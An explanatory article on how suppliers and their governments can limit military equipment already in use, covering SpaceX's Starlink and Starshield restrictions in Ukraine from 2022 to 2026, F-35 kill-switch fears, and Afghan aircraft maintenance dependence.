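# Supplier control over military equipment in use, from Starlink in Ukraine to fears of a kill switch in the F-35

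## How can a supplier control equipment that an army already has?

Supplier control over military equipment is the power to limit, stop or gradually degrade a weapon or service that an army already uses. The supplier (or vendor) is the company that provides the product and keeps it running. Its home government is a separate party with its own powers, including deciding what the company may export. Armies now depend on suppliers for satellite links, fighter software, commercial imagery, cloud computing and AI models, and many depend on a foreign government for navigation signals.

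Two recent episodes made the subject widely known. In March 2025 the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain took up an older rumour that Washington could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, collected the official denials and explained why they were less conclusive than they seemed. In October 2026, satellite terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection whenever the drones flew faster than about 160 km/h.

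Once an army has a rifle, the maker plays no further part in its use. The rifle can fire any ammunition of the right calibre, an armourer with a workshop can mend most of what breaks, and the factory has no way of knowing whether the rifle is in storage or in combat. The maker's country can refuse to sell more rifles, but it cannot affect the ones it has already sold.

An army that has a satellite terminal still depends on the supplier's network to use it. Starlink, the commercial internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, runs on more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit, according to Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Users reach the satellites through a portable dish, which SpaceX's network has to accept every time it connects. Starshield, the company's service for governments and armed forces, relies on the same larger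 network for some of its communications. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* describes Starlink as a "subscription service", and the phrase fits because the army has the hardware while somebody else pays SpaceX every month for its use.

Most modern equipment falls somewhere between the rifle and the terminal in how much it depends on its supplier, and it is becoming more like the terminal, mainly because of software. A weapon that runs on code needs corrections and fresh data throughout its service, so the army still depends on the maker after delivery. Armies have also come to depend more on suppliers for repairs. The Atlantic Council's *The right to repair is a modern combat readiness imperative*, by a writer with nearly two decades of military service, describes units that may not repair their own broken devices. They have to wait for the contractor's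 representative or call a hotline, and then ship the item back to the manufacturer. Suppliers also have a financial reason to keep control. *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) contrasts the armed forces' wish for more technical data with the industry's fear of losing revenue and control of its intellectual property. For drones, *Code, clouds, satellite*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, accepts imported commodity parts if several trusted sellers exist and Europe controls the design, the mission software and the encrypted data links.

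### Four kinds of dependence

A supplier has the most control over equipment that depends on a continuous service, because the equipment works only while the supplier's network does. Starshield is a clear example. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that the speed cap of October 2026 took effect overnight and without warning. Ground units with stationary terminals barely noticed it, but fast interceptor drones and mid-range strike drones lost their links. Full speed returned after about ten days. When a cap was imposed again in November, it applied only over Russian-held land, according to military sources cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

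Other equipment works on its own for a while but then needs new data or keys from the supplier. The F-35 carries a mission data file, a library of radar and other emissions that the aircraft uses to recognise and avoid threats. A US Air Force unit programs and tests these files for a list of allied customers, who pay the whole cost. Trevithick and Rogoway point out that American policy bars these customers from running independent tests outside the continental United States. If the files stopped coming, the jet would still fly as before, but its library would go out of date as the opponent changed its radars. The keys that unlock the military GPS signal also need replacing, but each key expires on a set date.

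Dependence on a supplier for spare parts and repair is much older, and Afghanistan in 2021 shows how quickly it can affect an air force. The United States had given the Afghan air force aircraft that Afghan mechanics could not maintain alone, and in May it decided to withdraw the contractors who could. Readiness of the AC-208, a light attack plane, fell from roughly 93 per cent in April and May to 63 per cent in June, according to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, estimated that 60 per cent of Black Hawk helicopters were grounded "in a matter of months", according to *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), a study by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR).

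Some of that drop would have happened even if every mechanic had stayed, because the Taliban were overrunning the country and aircraft were coming back damaged. A comparison between types of aircraft is more informative. At the end of 2020 Afghan mechanics did 95 per cent of the maintenance on the Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopter and at most 40 per cent on any other aircraft. The Americans were nevertheless replacing the Mi-17 with the Black Hawk, partly because Russian-made parts had become unavailable. The Black Hawk also depended on a foreign parts supplier and was harder to maintain, and the change pushed the expected date of Afghan self-sufficiency back to at least 2030.

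A supplier can build limits into equipment before delivery, so that no later action is needed. *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* (Trevithick, 2022) relayed a report that the United States had modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a missile with a much longer range than the rockets supplied with them. This would be an example of such a limit, but the report is doubtful. The military news site Task & Purpose found it unclear how anyone could have made such a change, and a Ukrainian military official doubted on technical grounds that it was possible. The United States later sent Ukraine ATACMS, and Ukraine fired them, as ABC News' *Ukraine uses long-range missiles secretly provided by US to hit Russian-held areas* reported. If the limit ever existed, either somebody had removed it by then or it did not cover every launcher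 Ukraine had.

The table compares the four. Its speeds are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a complicated weapon such as the F-35 can belong in several rows.

| Kind of dependence | How fast a cut-off bites | How selective it can be | Can the user tell it from a fault? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous service (Starshield link) | Seconds | Very: one device, one area, one speed | Not at first; tests elsewhere help | Yes, almost at once |
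| Periodic update or key (F-35 mission data) | Weeks, or the day a key expires | By customer or fleet | A missing delivery is obvious, a poorer one is not | Yes, when deliveries resume |
| Spare parts and repair (Afghan Black Hawks) | Months | By customer and by part | Often not, since shortages are normal | Slowly |
| Limit built in before delivery (HIMARS, as reported) | From the first day | Fixed when the equipment ships | Perhaps never, unless someone tries the forbidden use | Only by altering the equipment |

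Selectivity and reversibility matter as much as speed, I would say more, if the question is whether anyone will actually use the control.

A supplier can put pressure on a customer if it can slow a single service in a single province and restore it the following week. It would hardly ever use its control if its only option were to shut off every customer permanently.

It can be hard to tell a deliberate cut-off from a fault. According to Sega's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, Ukraine did so in October by having specialists run terminals at 180 km/h inside the European Union. The connection held there, and President Zelensky concluded that the restriction was deliberate. No similar test can show why a spare part is late. The F-35 supply chain leaves even American squadrons short of parts, so an allied air force whose orders are filled last could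 wait a long time before it knew whether the delay was deliberate.

Some dependence also goes unnoticed until someone checks for it. Flack's *Blind spot* discusses cameras meant for the Royal Navy's uncrewed K3 Scout boats. Routine testing reportedly found that the cameras were sending automatic "heartbeat" signals to an address in China. The Ministry of Defence found no evidence that anyone had accessed or compromised its data, and the cameras were disconnected from the internet. An outgoing signal falls far short of outside control of a boat, but the navy had bought a communications path that it apparently did not know about.

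### Stopping a weapon and commanding it

Four terms recur in these disputes, and people often use them loosely. Denial means stopping a service or function completely for a user, a place or a period. Degradation leaves it working but makes it worse, for example by slowing it down or supplying outdated data. Revocation withdraws the permission or key that lets a particular device or user connect, so it is one means of denial. A kill switch is a built-in function that lets someone disable equipment remotely and immediately. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) mentions in passing a working example from farm machinery, in which someone remotely locked John Deere tractors that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine.

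American military doctrine defines these terms a little differently. *JP 3-12*, the US manual on operations in cyberspace, uses "deny" as the umbrella term for preventing the use of a target function "by a specified level for a specified time". To degrade is to deny a percentage of capacity, to disrupt is to deny all of it temporarily, and to destroy is to deny all of it irreparably. The manual covers attacks on an enemy rather than a supplier limiting its own service, but its distinctions of level and time are useful for both. Which term fits also depends on whose loss one measures. A cap at 160 km/h degrades Starshield as a service, but it amounts to complete denial for an interceptor that must fly at 450 km/h to catch its target.

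A supplier can disable a weapon that has no kill switch by withholding support. Trevithick and Rogoway found no evidence of such a switch in the F-35 and argued that Washington would not need one, since the jets would deteriorate without support. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, similarly writes in RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* that the switch does not exist, but that cutting off parts, software, mission data or maintenance could eventually leave a fleet unusable.

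None of this lets the supplier operate the weapon. A supplier can stop a weapon by withholding something, such as a signal, a key or a part, without knowing where the weapon is or what it is doing. Commanding it remotely requires an open channel, credentials that the weapon's computer accepts, and functions that respond to remote instructions. The F-35 has a pilot and is "not a remote-controlled aircraft", as the Belgian chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said in March 2025. A drone on a satellite link does take remote orders, but they come from its operator, and the network only carries them. If the operator has encrypted the orders properly and kept the keys, whoever runs the network can block them but cannot read or forge them.

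Besides stopping equipment or commanding it, a supplier could feed it false information. *JP 3-12* calls this manipulation and notes that a network attacked in this way may appear to work normally until physical effects reveal the attack. Whoever writes a fighter's threat library could in principle leave out a radar, and the pilot, still in command of the aircraft, would fly it into danger. Trevithick and Rogoway raise a related idea as speculation, that the United States might ground a customer's F-35s by sending bad data through their logistics network. Doing so would breach the contract and might endanger the rest of the fleet, and they do not claim to know that it is feasible.

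### Who holds the control

A company can hold this power by itself, often through a contract. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the US Department of Defense cannot maintain its weapons without contractors' manuals and technical data, and does not always plan properly to get the rights to them. Maintainers of the Navy's F/A-18 fighter spent years trying to obtain the data rights for one type of cable, failed, and took the cables out of grounded aircraft instead, according to Military Times' *Navy cannibalizing materiel for spare parts, watchdog says* (2025). In July 2026 the second-in-command of the Marine Corps was still complaining of "significant" trouble from contractors' limits on repair data, in a letter covered by Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). The companies were presumably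 protecting their business rather than trying to disarm a customer, but aircraft still stayed on the ground.

AI suppliers have similar power. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists ways they can shape military decisions without command authority, including restricting use, issuing updates that alter a model's recommendations, and withdrawing access. The preprint adds that even the possibility of withdrawal changes the bargaining, particularly once an institution has built its routines around one family of models.

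A home government can also act through the company. According to a commentary from DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, the United States has broad legal authority to refuse arms exports and to restrict products that contain American components, and many defence products need regular updates and maintenance that could be delayed. The company may have to comply even if it has no dispute with its customer. In the Afghan case, for example, the mechanics worked for contractors, but Washington decided to pull them out.

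In the third arrangement, a government runs the system itself, as the United States does with GPS, so no company is involved that could object, leak or take the blame. The F-35 combines all three arrangements, since its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, keeps key data rights, the US government controls exports, and a US Air Force unit produces the mission data.

An army can know that these holders exist without knowing which of them has just acted. Musk has said that Washington sets Starshield's speed limit, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called it Musk's decision. Mint reported that Musk ordered the first limits in October 2026, but Reuters, according to TechRadar, pointed to the White House. By late November neither SpaceX nor the US government had admitted responsibility.

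## How can SpaceX cut off one terminal, one area or one speed?

SpaceX can refuse service to one dish, one district or anything that moves above a chosen speed, because every Starlink connection depends on software that the company runs centrally. Most of these controls have everyday commercial uses, such as cutting off customers who stop paying, take a dish into a country where Starlink has no licence, or use a cheap household plan on an aeroplane. In February 2026 the company used the same kinds of control against the Russian army.

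### From the dish to the internet

The dish, or user terminal, is an antenna with its own computer. Wouters (2022), in *Glitched On Earth*, took one apart and found a GPS receiver and a secure element, a chip that stores cryptographic keys and makes them hard to copy. The receiver supplies the terminal's position, and successive positions give its speed. The keys prove the terminal's identity, which Starlink compared to a phone's SIM card in a 2022 note to security researchers. An attacker should not be able to create a new identity or easily copy an existing one, but SpaceX should be able to revoke one easily.

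The terminal then needs a satellite, and Tanveer, Puchol and colleagues (2023) worked out how it gets one in *Making Sense of Constellations*. They ran four terminals in Europe and the United States, sent a packet of data every 20 milliseconds, and measured how long each took to return. The delay changed abruptly at the 12th, 27th, 42nd and 57th second of every minute, at all four sites at once. Because the gradual movement of satellites overhead cannot produce that pattern, they concluded that a global controller assigns every terminal to a satellite every 15 seconds. They also found a SpaceX regulatory filing that describes such a controller.

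*Starfield* (2026), a study of how to link satellites together, instead describes the terminal as choosing its own satellite. The measurements support the view that a central controller chooses, and so does Starlink's security note, in which the company says a terminal can "request" a different path through the network. A controller that assigns satellites could presumably also decline to assign one, which would be an efficient way to refuse service. But Tanveer and colleagues studied how the controller picks satellites and did not observe it refusing service to a terminal.

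The satellite usually sends the traffic straight down to a ground station, as *A Large-Scale IPv6-Based Measurement of the Starlink Network* (2024) explains. If no ground station is in view, lasers carry the traffic between satellites until it reaches one that can send it down. Cables then take it to a point of presence, the site where Starlink's network joins the public internet. *StarLoc* (2026) counts about 65 publicly known points of presence and notes that the one assigned to a user may be thousands of kilometres away. A dish in eastern Ukraine can therefore work with no other Starlink equipment nearby, and SpaceX can cut it off without equipment or staff of its own in the country.

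The satellites carry user traffic only in encrypted form, according to Starlink's note. Quarkslab, a security firm that analysed the terminal's software, thinks that one program "probably" sets up an encrypted tunnel using the secure element. If so, SpaceX could also refuse a connection at the far end of that tunnel, since a terminal with a revoked key would fail the opening exchange. Quarkslab also found that several programs on the dish communicate with Starlink's cloud services, separately from the user's internet traffic.

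SpaceX has more direct control over terminals on vehicles, ships and aircraft. FCC rules, which govern radio use in the United States, require a control centre to monitor such terminals, and each terminal must obey a "disable transmission" command. The command is meant to stop radio interference, but it amounts to a kill switch for the dish. In its *Application for Blanket Licensed High Performance Earth Stations in Motion* (2021), SpaceX promised that its rugged mobile model would comply within 100 milliseconds of receiving the command.

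### The separate controls

Starlink publishes a list of dashboard alerts, including more than a dozen that show users why the network has disabled or restricted a device. The table groups the main controls and marks what outsiders still have to infer.

| Control | What stops the service | What it can single out | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and device | A cancelled or disabled account, or a revoked identity | One customer or one dish | Which part of the network turns the dish away |
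| Area | An unsupported country, a blocked cell, or too great a distance from the registered address | A country or a district | How large the cells are |
| Speed | More than 10 mph on a stationary plan, or more than the set limit on a mobile one | Fast-moving dishes on a given plan | Whether the dish or the network makes the decision |
| Software | A version too old for the network | Dishes that have missed updates | Whether SpaceX has used updates to enforce a military restriction |
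| Direct command | An order to stop transmitting | One moving dish | Whether SpaceX uses it for anything except interference |

SpaceX had already cut off individual terminals on a large scale outside Ukraine. *Starlink disconnects users in Myanmar* (Forrester, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the company disabled some 2,500 terminals in Myanmar, where Starlink was not yet on sale and people had smuggled dishes across the border. SpaceX has since begun to link terminals more closely to the people who use them. *Starlink Asks Some LEO Satellite Broadband Customers to Show Passports* (ISPreview, 2026) describes a rule requiring customers who use the service abroad to register their passport details or risk suspension.

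Starlink controls service by area through cells, the patches of ground into which it divides its coverage. According to the 2022 note, the terminal calculates its exact position but gives the satellite only its cell. SpaceX does not publish a simple figure for cell size. Geerling's *Starlink Roaming makes mobile usage possible* reproduces a company planning rule of about 100 customers per 300 square kilometres, an area about 17 km on each side. The rule gives a density rather than a cell's dimensions, but it hints that cells are much larger than a trench or a village. The dish could apply a finer boundary, since it has its exact position. Starlink's list also includes an alert for a dish whose location is unknown, so jamming or covering the GPS receiver may simply cut the user's connection.

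SpaceX sells Starlink plans with different speed limits. Starlink plans used to work in motion at up to 450 mph (about 724 km/h). The Mobile Internet Resource Center, which advises people who live and travel in vehicles, reported that the company had cut the limit on its Roam and Priority plans to 100 mph and created two new categories, Aviation 300MPH and Aviation 450MPH. The change took effect on 1 March 2026, according to a forum post, *New 100 mph speed limit for roam and priority plans*. The dishes stayed the same, so the limit is evidently a setting that SpaceX can change for one group of customers without changing it for others. The new limit matches the 160 km/h cap on Ukrainian drones in October 2026, but that does not show who ordered the cap.

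Software updates are slower but reach further. Starlink sent out new software roughly every week in 2022, and the terminals accept only programs that SpaceX has signed. A user cannot keep an old version indefinitely, because a dish with badly outdated software can no longer connect to satellites, a fault covered by another of Starlink's alerts. Wouters ran unauthorised code on a terminal by opening it and disturbing its power supply at a precise moment during start-up. SpaceX replied that the attack gave no access to other terminals or to satellites, and that it treats every dish as "inherently untrusted". An army with good technicians could perhaps remove a limit that exists only inside the dish, but SpaceX could still revoke that dish's identity.

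### Two armies in one cell

Russian troops were using Starlink by 2024, although SpaceX does not sell it in Russia. Traders imported terminals through third countries and activated them in the names of people there, according to The Insider's *No connection*. Nordsint's *A mistake in the declarations* (2026) found Russian vendors offering rugged dishes with worldwide service plans. One vendor wrote on Telegram that it managed dishes for soldiers in the "Special Military Operation", the Kremlin's name for the war.

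SpaceX could block Starlink deep inside occupied territory without much harm to Ukraine. Near the front, a geographic limit did not work because both armies were in the same places. The Insider describes small assault groups slipping between enemy positions across a wide "gray zone", where friendly and hostile troops are often mixed together. SpaceX could cut off the Russians in a cell there only by disconnecting the Ukrainians too. A more exact boundary would have helped only until one side advanced, and a Ukrainian unit that crossed it would have lost its connection mid-attack.

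SpaceX also could not easily tell Ukrainian and Russian users apart by their accounts. Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, and only half had come through official channels. Soldiers had bought many of the others themselves, and volunteers had donated more. A dish that a Polish charity had sent to a Ukrainian battalion and one that a Russian trader had activated under a borrowed name could both appear to belong to a foreign customer travelling in Ukraine. To separate them, SpaceX needed a list of friendly terminals, which only Ukraine could compile.

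### February 2026

The use of Starlink on drones finally forced action. An onboard terminal let a distant operator steer a drone in real time at low altitude, and Ukrainian jamming had little effect on the link. The Insider refers to videos of strikes 50 to 250 km behind the front from late 2025, while *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) gives a range of up to 80 km. On 27 January 2026, a drone that reportedly used Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people.

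DroneXL, a trade blog, gives the most detailed chronology. Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had contacted SpaceX the day before the train attack, and by 31 January the company was cutting off terminals that moved faster than about 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones Russia was using. The cap affected Russian and Ukrainian drones alike, but terminals in trenches and command posts on both sides kept working. Ukraine accepted the limit on its own drones as part of a quick measure against the most urgent problem.

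The second measure was a whitelist, which limited service in Ukraine to approved terminals. Some accounts date it to 1 February and others to 5 February, mainly because they describe different events. Fedorov announced the plan on 1 February according to DroneXL, or on 2 February according to The Insider. Russian channels began to report failures on the evening of 4 February, and the mass disconnection came on 5 February. DroneXL's article was researched with AI tools, so its dates need some support, but bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) also dates the mass disruption to 5 February.

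Soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battlefield management system. Civilians and companies used Diia, the state's online services portal, or went to a public service centre. Ukraine decided which terminals belonged on the list, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. Russia could no longer replace a blocked terminal by smuggling in another, because the new one would need Ukrainian approval before it worked. Previously, a smuggled terminal had worked unless somebody identified it as hostile.

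Some Ukrainian units also lost their connections because they had not registered in time. Fedorov said the list was at first updated only once a day, according to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the minister, urged troops to submit details of their private and donated dishes. He promised that nobody would later take the dishes away or assign them to another unit, according to Kyiv Post's *Musk Shuts Down Russian Army Starlink Terminals in Ukraine*. His promise suggests that some soldiers had not reported their dishes because they feared losing them.

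The Russians then paid Ukrainians to register Russian terminals on the list in their own names. Ukraine's headquarters for prisoners of war said that Russia was also blackmailing prisoners' families into doing this. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service, which they said brought them nearly $6,000, the locations of almost 2,500 Russian terminals and the names of 31 Ukrainians willing to help Russia. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation.

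### How much did the cut-off achieve?

Beskrestnov called the result a "catastrophe" for Russia and said that assaults had stopped in many areas, but as a Ukrainian official he had an interest in saying so. Complaints from pro-war Russian bloggers are better evidence, because the bloggers were embarrassing their own side. Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level. Vladimir Romanov wrote that most command posts had lost their video feeds and were relying on radios that the enemy could monitor. Some of these bloggers were also campaigning for better equipment and may have exaggerated. The partisan group Atesh claimed that a Russian unit had killed 12 of its own men in the confusion, but this remains unverified.

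The Russian defence ministry denied that losing the terminals had done serious harm. Deputy minister Alexei Krivoruchko said the loss had not affected the intensity or effectiveness of drone operations. Valery Tishkov, head of military communications, said only individual units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy. These claims are hard to reconcile with troops publicly asking for donations to replace their lost links.

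Ukrainian figures on Russian attacks cannot establish that the cut-off stopped Russian assaults, although it may have done so in particular places. The General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. However, the fall began three days before the whitelist took effect, and the speed cap was already in force on 1 February. The average for January and February was around 180 a day, so the fall was mostly a return to normal after one exceptionally violent day.

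The cut-off's effect on territory is also uncertain. Ukrainian forces retook more than 200 square kilometres in the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions in less than a week, according to calculations based on data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The Insider also gives a more conservative estimate of 49 square kilometres for the sectors south of Zaporizhzhia and north of Huliaipole. NATO officials directly attributed the gains to the Starlink shutdown, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the south, and an attack with fresh troops might have gained ground anyway. The cut-off most likely made a planned or opportune offensive easier, but nobody has shown how much of the gain it caused.

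Kolomychenko expected the Russian army to suffer "inconvenience and inefficiency" but no collapse of command, because it still had radios, field telephones and fibre-optic cable. The available satellite substitute, Gazprom's Yamal system, was expensive and slow, and its large dish was easy to spot from the air. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command.

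The effect on Starlink-guided drones seems clearer. Rubikon, the Russian drone centre that had been publishing videos of deep strikes, posted none from the start of February until The Insider's report. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniya drones hitting supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. Rubikon chooses what it publishes, so the lack of videos doesn't prove that the strikes stopped. But these drones couldn't be steered without the satellite link, whereas an infantry company that lost Starlink could lay a cable.

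### When the central software fails

On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed for users around the world. *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, puts the start at about 19:13 UTC and the full recovery at about 21:44, which agrees with SpaceX's figure of two and a half hours. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured a drop in traffic to 16 per cent of its normal level, as Malik reported in *Starlink suffers rare global outage as software failure disrupts services worldwide*.

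Michael Nicolls, Starlink's vice-president of engineering, blamed the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network". According to an industry report, SpaceX had told resellers about a faulty upgrade to the computers on the ground that coordinate the satellites. ThousandEyes, working from outside the company, had reached a compatible conclusion. Every region failed at once. Each satellite circles the Earth in a little over 90 minutes, so broken satellites would have caused an outage that moved from region to region as they passed overhead. Many terminals could not find a satellite, while others reached a ground station but could get no further.

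The satellites and dishes were intact but useless without the software that assigned connections and directed traffic. A second Starlink dish would not have helped, because it would have depended on the same software. The Insider reports that technical outages that summer disrupted Ukrainian combat operations, although nobody had intended to cut Ukraine off.

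## What did SpaceX restrict in Ukraine from 2022 to 2025?

In July 2025, the day after a global Starlink failure, Reuters reported that Elon Musk had ordered the service cut off around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. People often confuse this with three other episodes. Musk has confirmed that he refused to switch Starlink on near Crimea that same month. In February 2023 SpaceX's president said publicly that the company had limited Ukraine's use of Starlink with drones. In early 2025 American negotiators reportedly threatened to cut Ukraine off completely, but the cut-off never came. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for both the Kherson order and the 2025 threat. SpaceX disputes the Kherson report, and Musk disputes the report of the threat.

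### Crimea: a refusal

Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, but they lost their connection and washed ashore. The incident became public a year later through the biography *Elon Musk*, in which Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 km of the Crimean coast. CNN and the Washington Post repeated the claim on 7 September 2023 (Snopes, 2023), and both later corrected their reports.

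Musk replied the same day that "SpaceX did not deactivate anything", because the regions in question had never been active, Fortune (2023) reported. He said that Ukrainian officials had made an emergency request for coverage all the way to Sevastopol, and that he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson corrected his account within two days. He had thought Musk made the decision on the night of the attack, but Musk "now says" the policy was already in place and the Ukrainians did not know about it, according to Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one*.

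The corrected story therefore also comes from Musk, and it has two versions. Musk says there was never any coverage to remove. According to The Washington Post's correction, which The Daily Wire reproduced, he had "already" disabled coverage near the coast before the attack began. In both versions, the drones would have lost their connection at the same place. But if the Post's wording is right, SpaceX had earlier withdrawn a service, or at least set a boundary, without telling the army that relied on it.

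The best evidence of a refusal predates the book. In October 2022 Ian Bremmer, head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, wrote to his subscribers that Musk had told him he had turned down Ukrainian requests for coverage in Crimea because of the "potential for escalation". Musk replied, "Nobody should trust Bremmer", as the Financial Times reported in *Starlink system being used in Ukraine*. In September 2023 Musk himself gave much the same account as Bremmer.

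Musk also gave a legal reason at a conference on 11 September 2023, saying that American sanctions on Russia prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without explicit government approval. He added that he would have obeyed a directive from President Biden to switch the service on, but that none came. Snopes asked the US Treasury whether the sanctions had that effect but had received no answer when it published. If they did, Musk could not lawfully have agreed that night, and his fear of escalation mattered less than he and his critics have suggested.

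### Kherson: a withdrawal

Ukrainian soldiers noticed the outages around Kherson long before anyone reported an order from Musk. In early October 2022 a senior Ukrainian official told the Financial Times about a "catastrophic" loss of communication in the preceding weeks. *Ukrainian forces report Starlink outages during push against Russia*, the newspaper's article as reprinted by Obshchaya Gazeta, describes terminals failing as troops crossed the front line into Russian-held territory. The outages were worst around Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. Three soldiers at the front confirmed the problem, but two other military sources said their terminals worked in newly liberated areas, including part of the Kherson region.

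Roman Sinicyn, whose charity supplied terminals to the army, thought SpaceX was blocking Russian use and unintentionally cutting off Ukrainians in places they had retaken so recently that Kyiv had not announced it. Some terminals that had failed on a Friday worked again by Sunday morning, after the Financial Times had published its first report. A Ukrainian official argued that jamming could not have changed so quickly, though Western officials still thought Russian jamming might explain some of the failures.

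The Reuters investigation gave a different cause. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk had told Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer at SpaceX's offices in California, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), which reprinted much of the Reuters article. One of the three recalled Nicolls telling colleagues, "We have to do this." Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. The cut also affected other Russian-held areas, including part of Donetsk province. One source dated the shutdown to 30 September 2022, and the other two could say only that it happened around then.

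Surveillance drones lost their connections, and long-range artillery, which relied on Starlink for aiming, struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, a town east of Kherson. Five people told Reuters about panicked calls from Ukrainian officials to the Pentagon, which had few explanations. SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" without identifying an error. Musk and Nicolls did not respond.

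The outage is well established, since soldiers and officials described it within days. Three unnamed people described the order, and they agree on who gave it and roughly when. SpaceX's reply included nothing specific to counter their account. The claim about Beryslav is weaker because it comes from two people on the Ukrainian side, who might welcome an outside explanation for a failed operation. The wider offensive also did not stop for long. On 4 October, Stepanenko, Hird and colleagues still reported "significant gains" in the Kherson region in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 4*, and Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November. A failed encirclement can still harm the attacker, because troops who escape can fight again elsewhere.

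Sinicyn may also have been right about other parts of the front. The Financial Times' sources described weeks of failures from Kharkiv to Kherson, and one order given around 30 September cannot have caused the earlier ones. Isaacson told GeekWire that Musk had been deciding "on the fly" where to place geofences in the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine that includes Donetsk. There may have been several such decisions, some aimed at Russian users and some at Ukrainian advances. Soldiers who lost their connection could not tell which kind had affected them.

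### February 2023: a limit

On 8 February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that Starlink was "never intended to be weaponized" (Breaking Defense, 2023). When reporters then asked her about Ukraine's use of it to control drones, she said, "There are things that we can do, and have done," but would not say what they were (Roulette, 2023, *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*). By her account, the army could use Starlink to communicate but not "for offensive purposes", and SpaceX's agreement with Ukraine was for humanitarian uses, such as connecting hospitals, banks and families.

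Starlink's published terms went further than Shotwell did. Under those terms, the service was "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry", as quoted in *SpaceX never intended Starlink internet to be 'weaponized' in Ukraine, says COO* (Duffy, 2023). Taken literally, that rules out drones that shoot down missiles as well as drones that bomb fuel depots.

Even the looser rule was hard to apply. A drone operator told the Financial Times in October 2022 that he used five Starlink terminals to send live pictures of the battlefield to his colleagues. The dish stayed on the ground and carried only video, which sounds like permitted communication, but other units, including artillery crews, used such video to choose targets. Shotwell said "We didn't think about it" when a reporter asked whether SpaceX had expected offensive use of the terminals it shipped to a war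 zone.

Her remarks are good evidence that SpaceX had imposed limits, because a named executive said so on the record and had no obvious reason to invent them. They give almost no detail on how the limits worked, when they began or how many drones they affected. SpaceX could have used a geofence or a speed threshold. When asked whether the outages of late 2022 were connected with these efforts, she said she was not sure she knew the answer. Reuters could not establish in 2025 whether the Kherson cut was one of the measures she meant.

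SpaceX did not apply the rule evenly. The US Army was using Starlink in experiments meant to help it fire on targets faster, according to Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023). Nor did the rule hold in Ukraine, where by the summer of 2026 Ukrainian forces were controlling mid-range strike drones over Starlink, sometimes launching more than 50 in a day, according to TechRadar. Musk invoked the rule again that October, saying "We simply enforced our terms", according to Zoria's *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (2026). When a company leaves a rule unenforced for long periods, an army has little idea of what it can safely build.

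### Early 2025: a threat and a promise

The 2025 threat to cut off Starlink reportedly came from the American government. Washington wanted a large share of Ukraine's critical minerals in return for wartime aid, and President Zelensky had turned down its first proposal. Three sources told Reuters that American negotiators then raised the possibility of a cutoff, according to Global News' *U.S. threatened to cut Ukraine's Starlink access over minerals* (2025). Only one of them, who had been briefed on the talks, said that Ukraine was warned of an "imminent shutoff" unless it reached a deal. That warning reportedly came during a meeting on 20 February between Zelensky and Keith Kellogg, the American envoy.

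Musk called the report "false" and accused Reuters of lying, but Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal* noted that he gave no evidence. His denial and the report could both be honest, because negotiators could have threatened to cut Starlink without asking Musk, who knew his own intentions but may not have known about every conversation in Kyiv. The White House, the Pentagon and the Ukrainian embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

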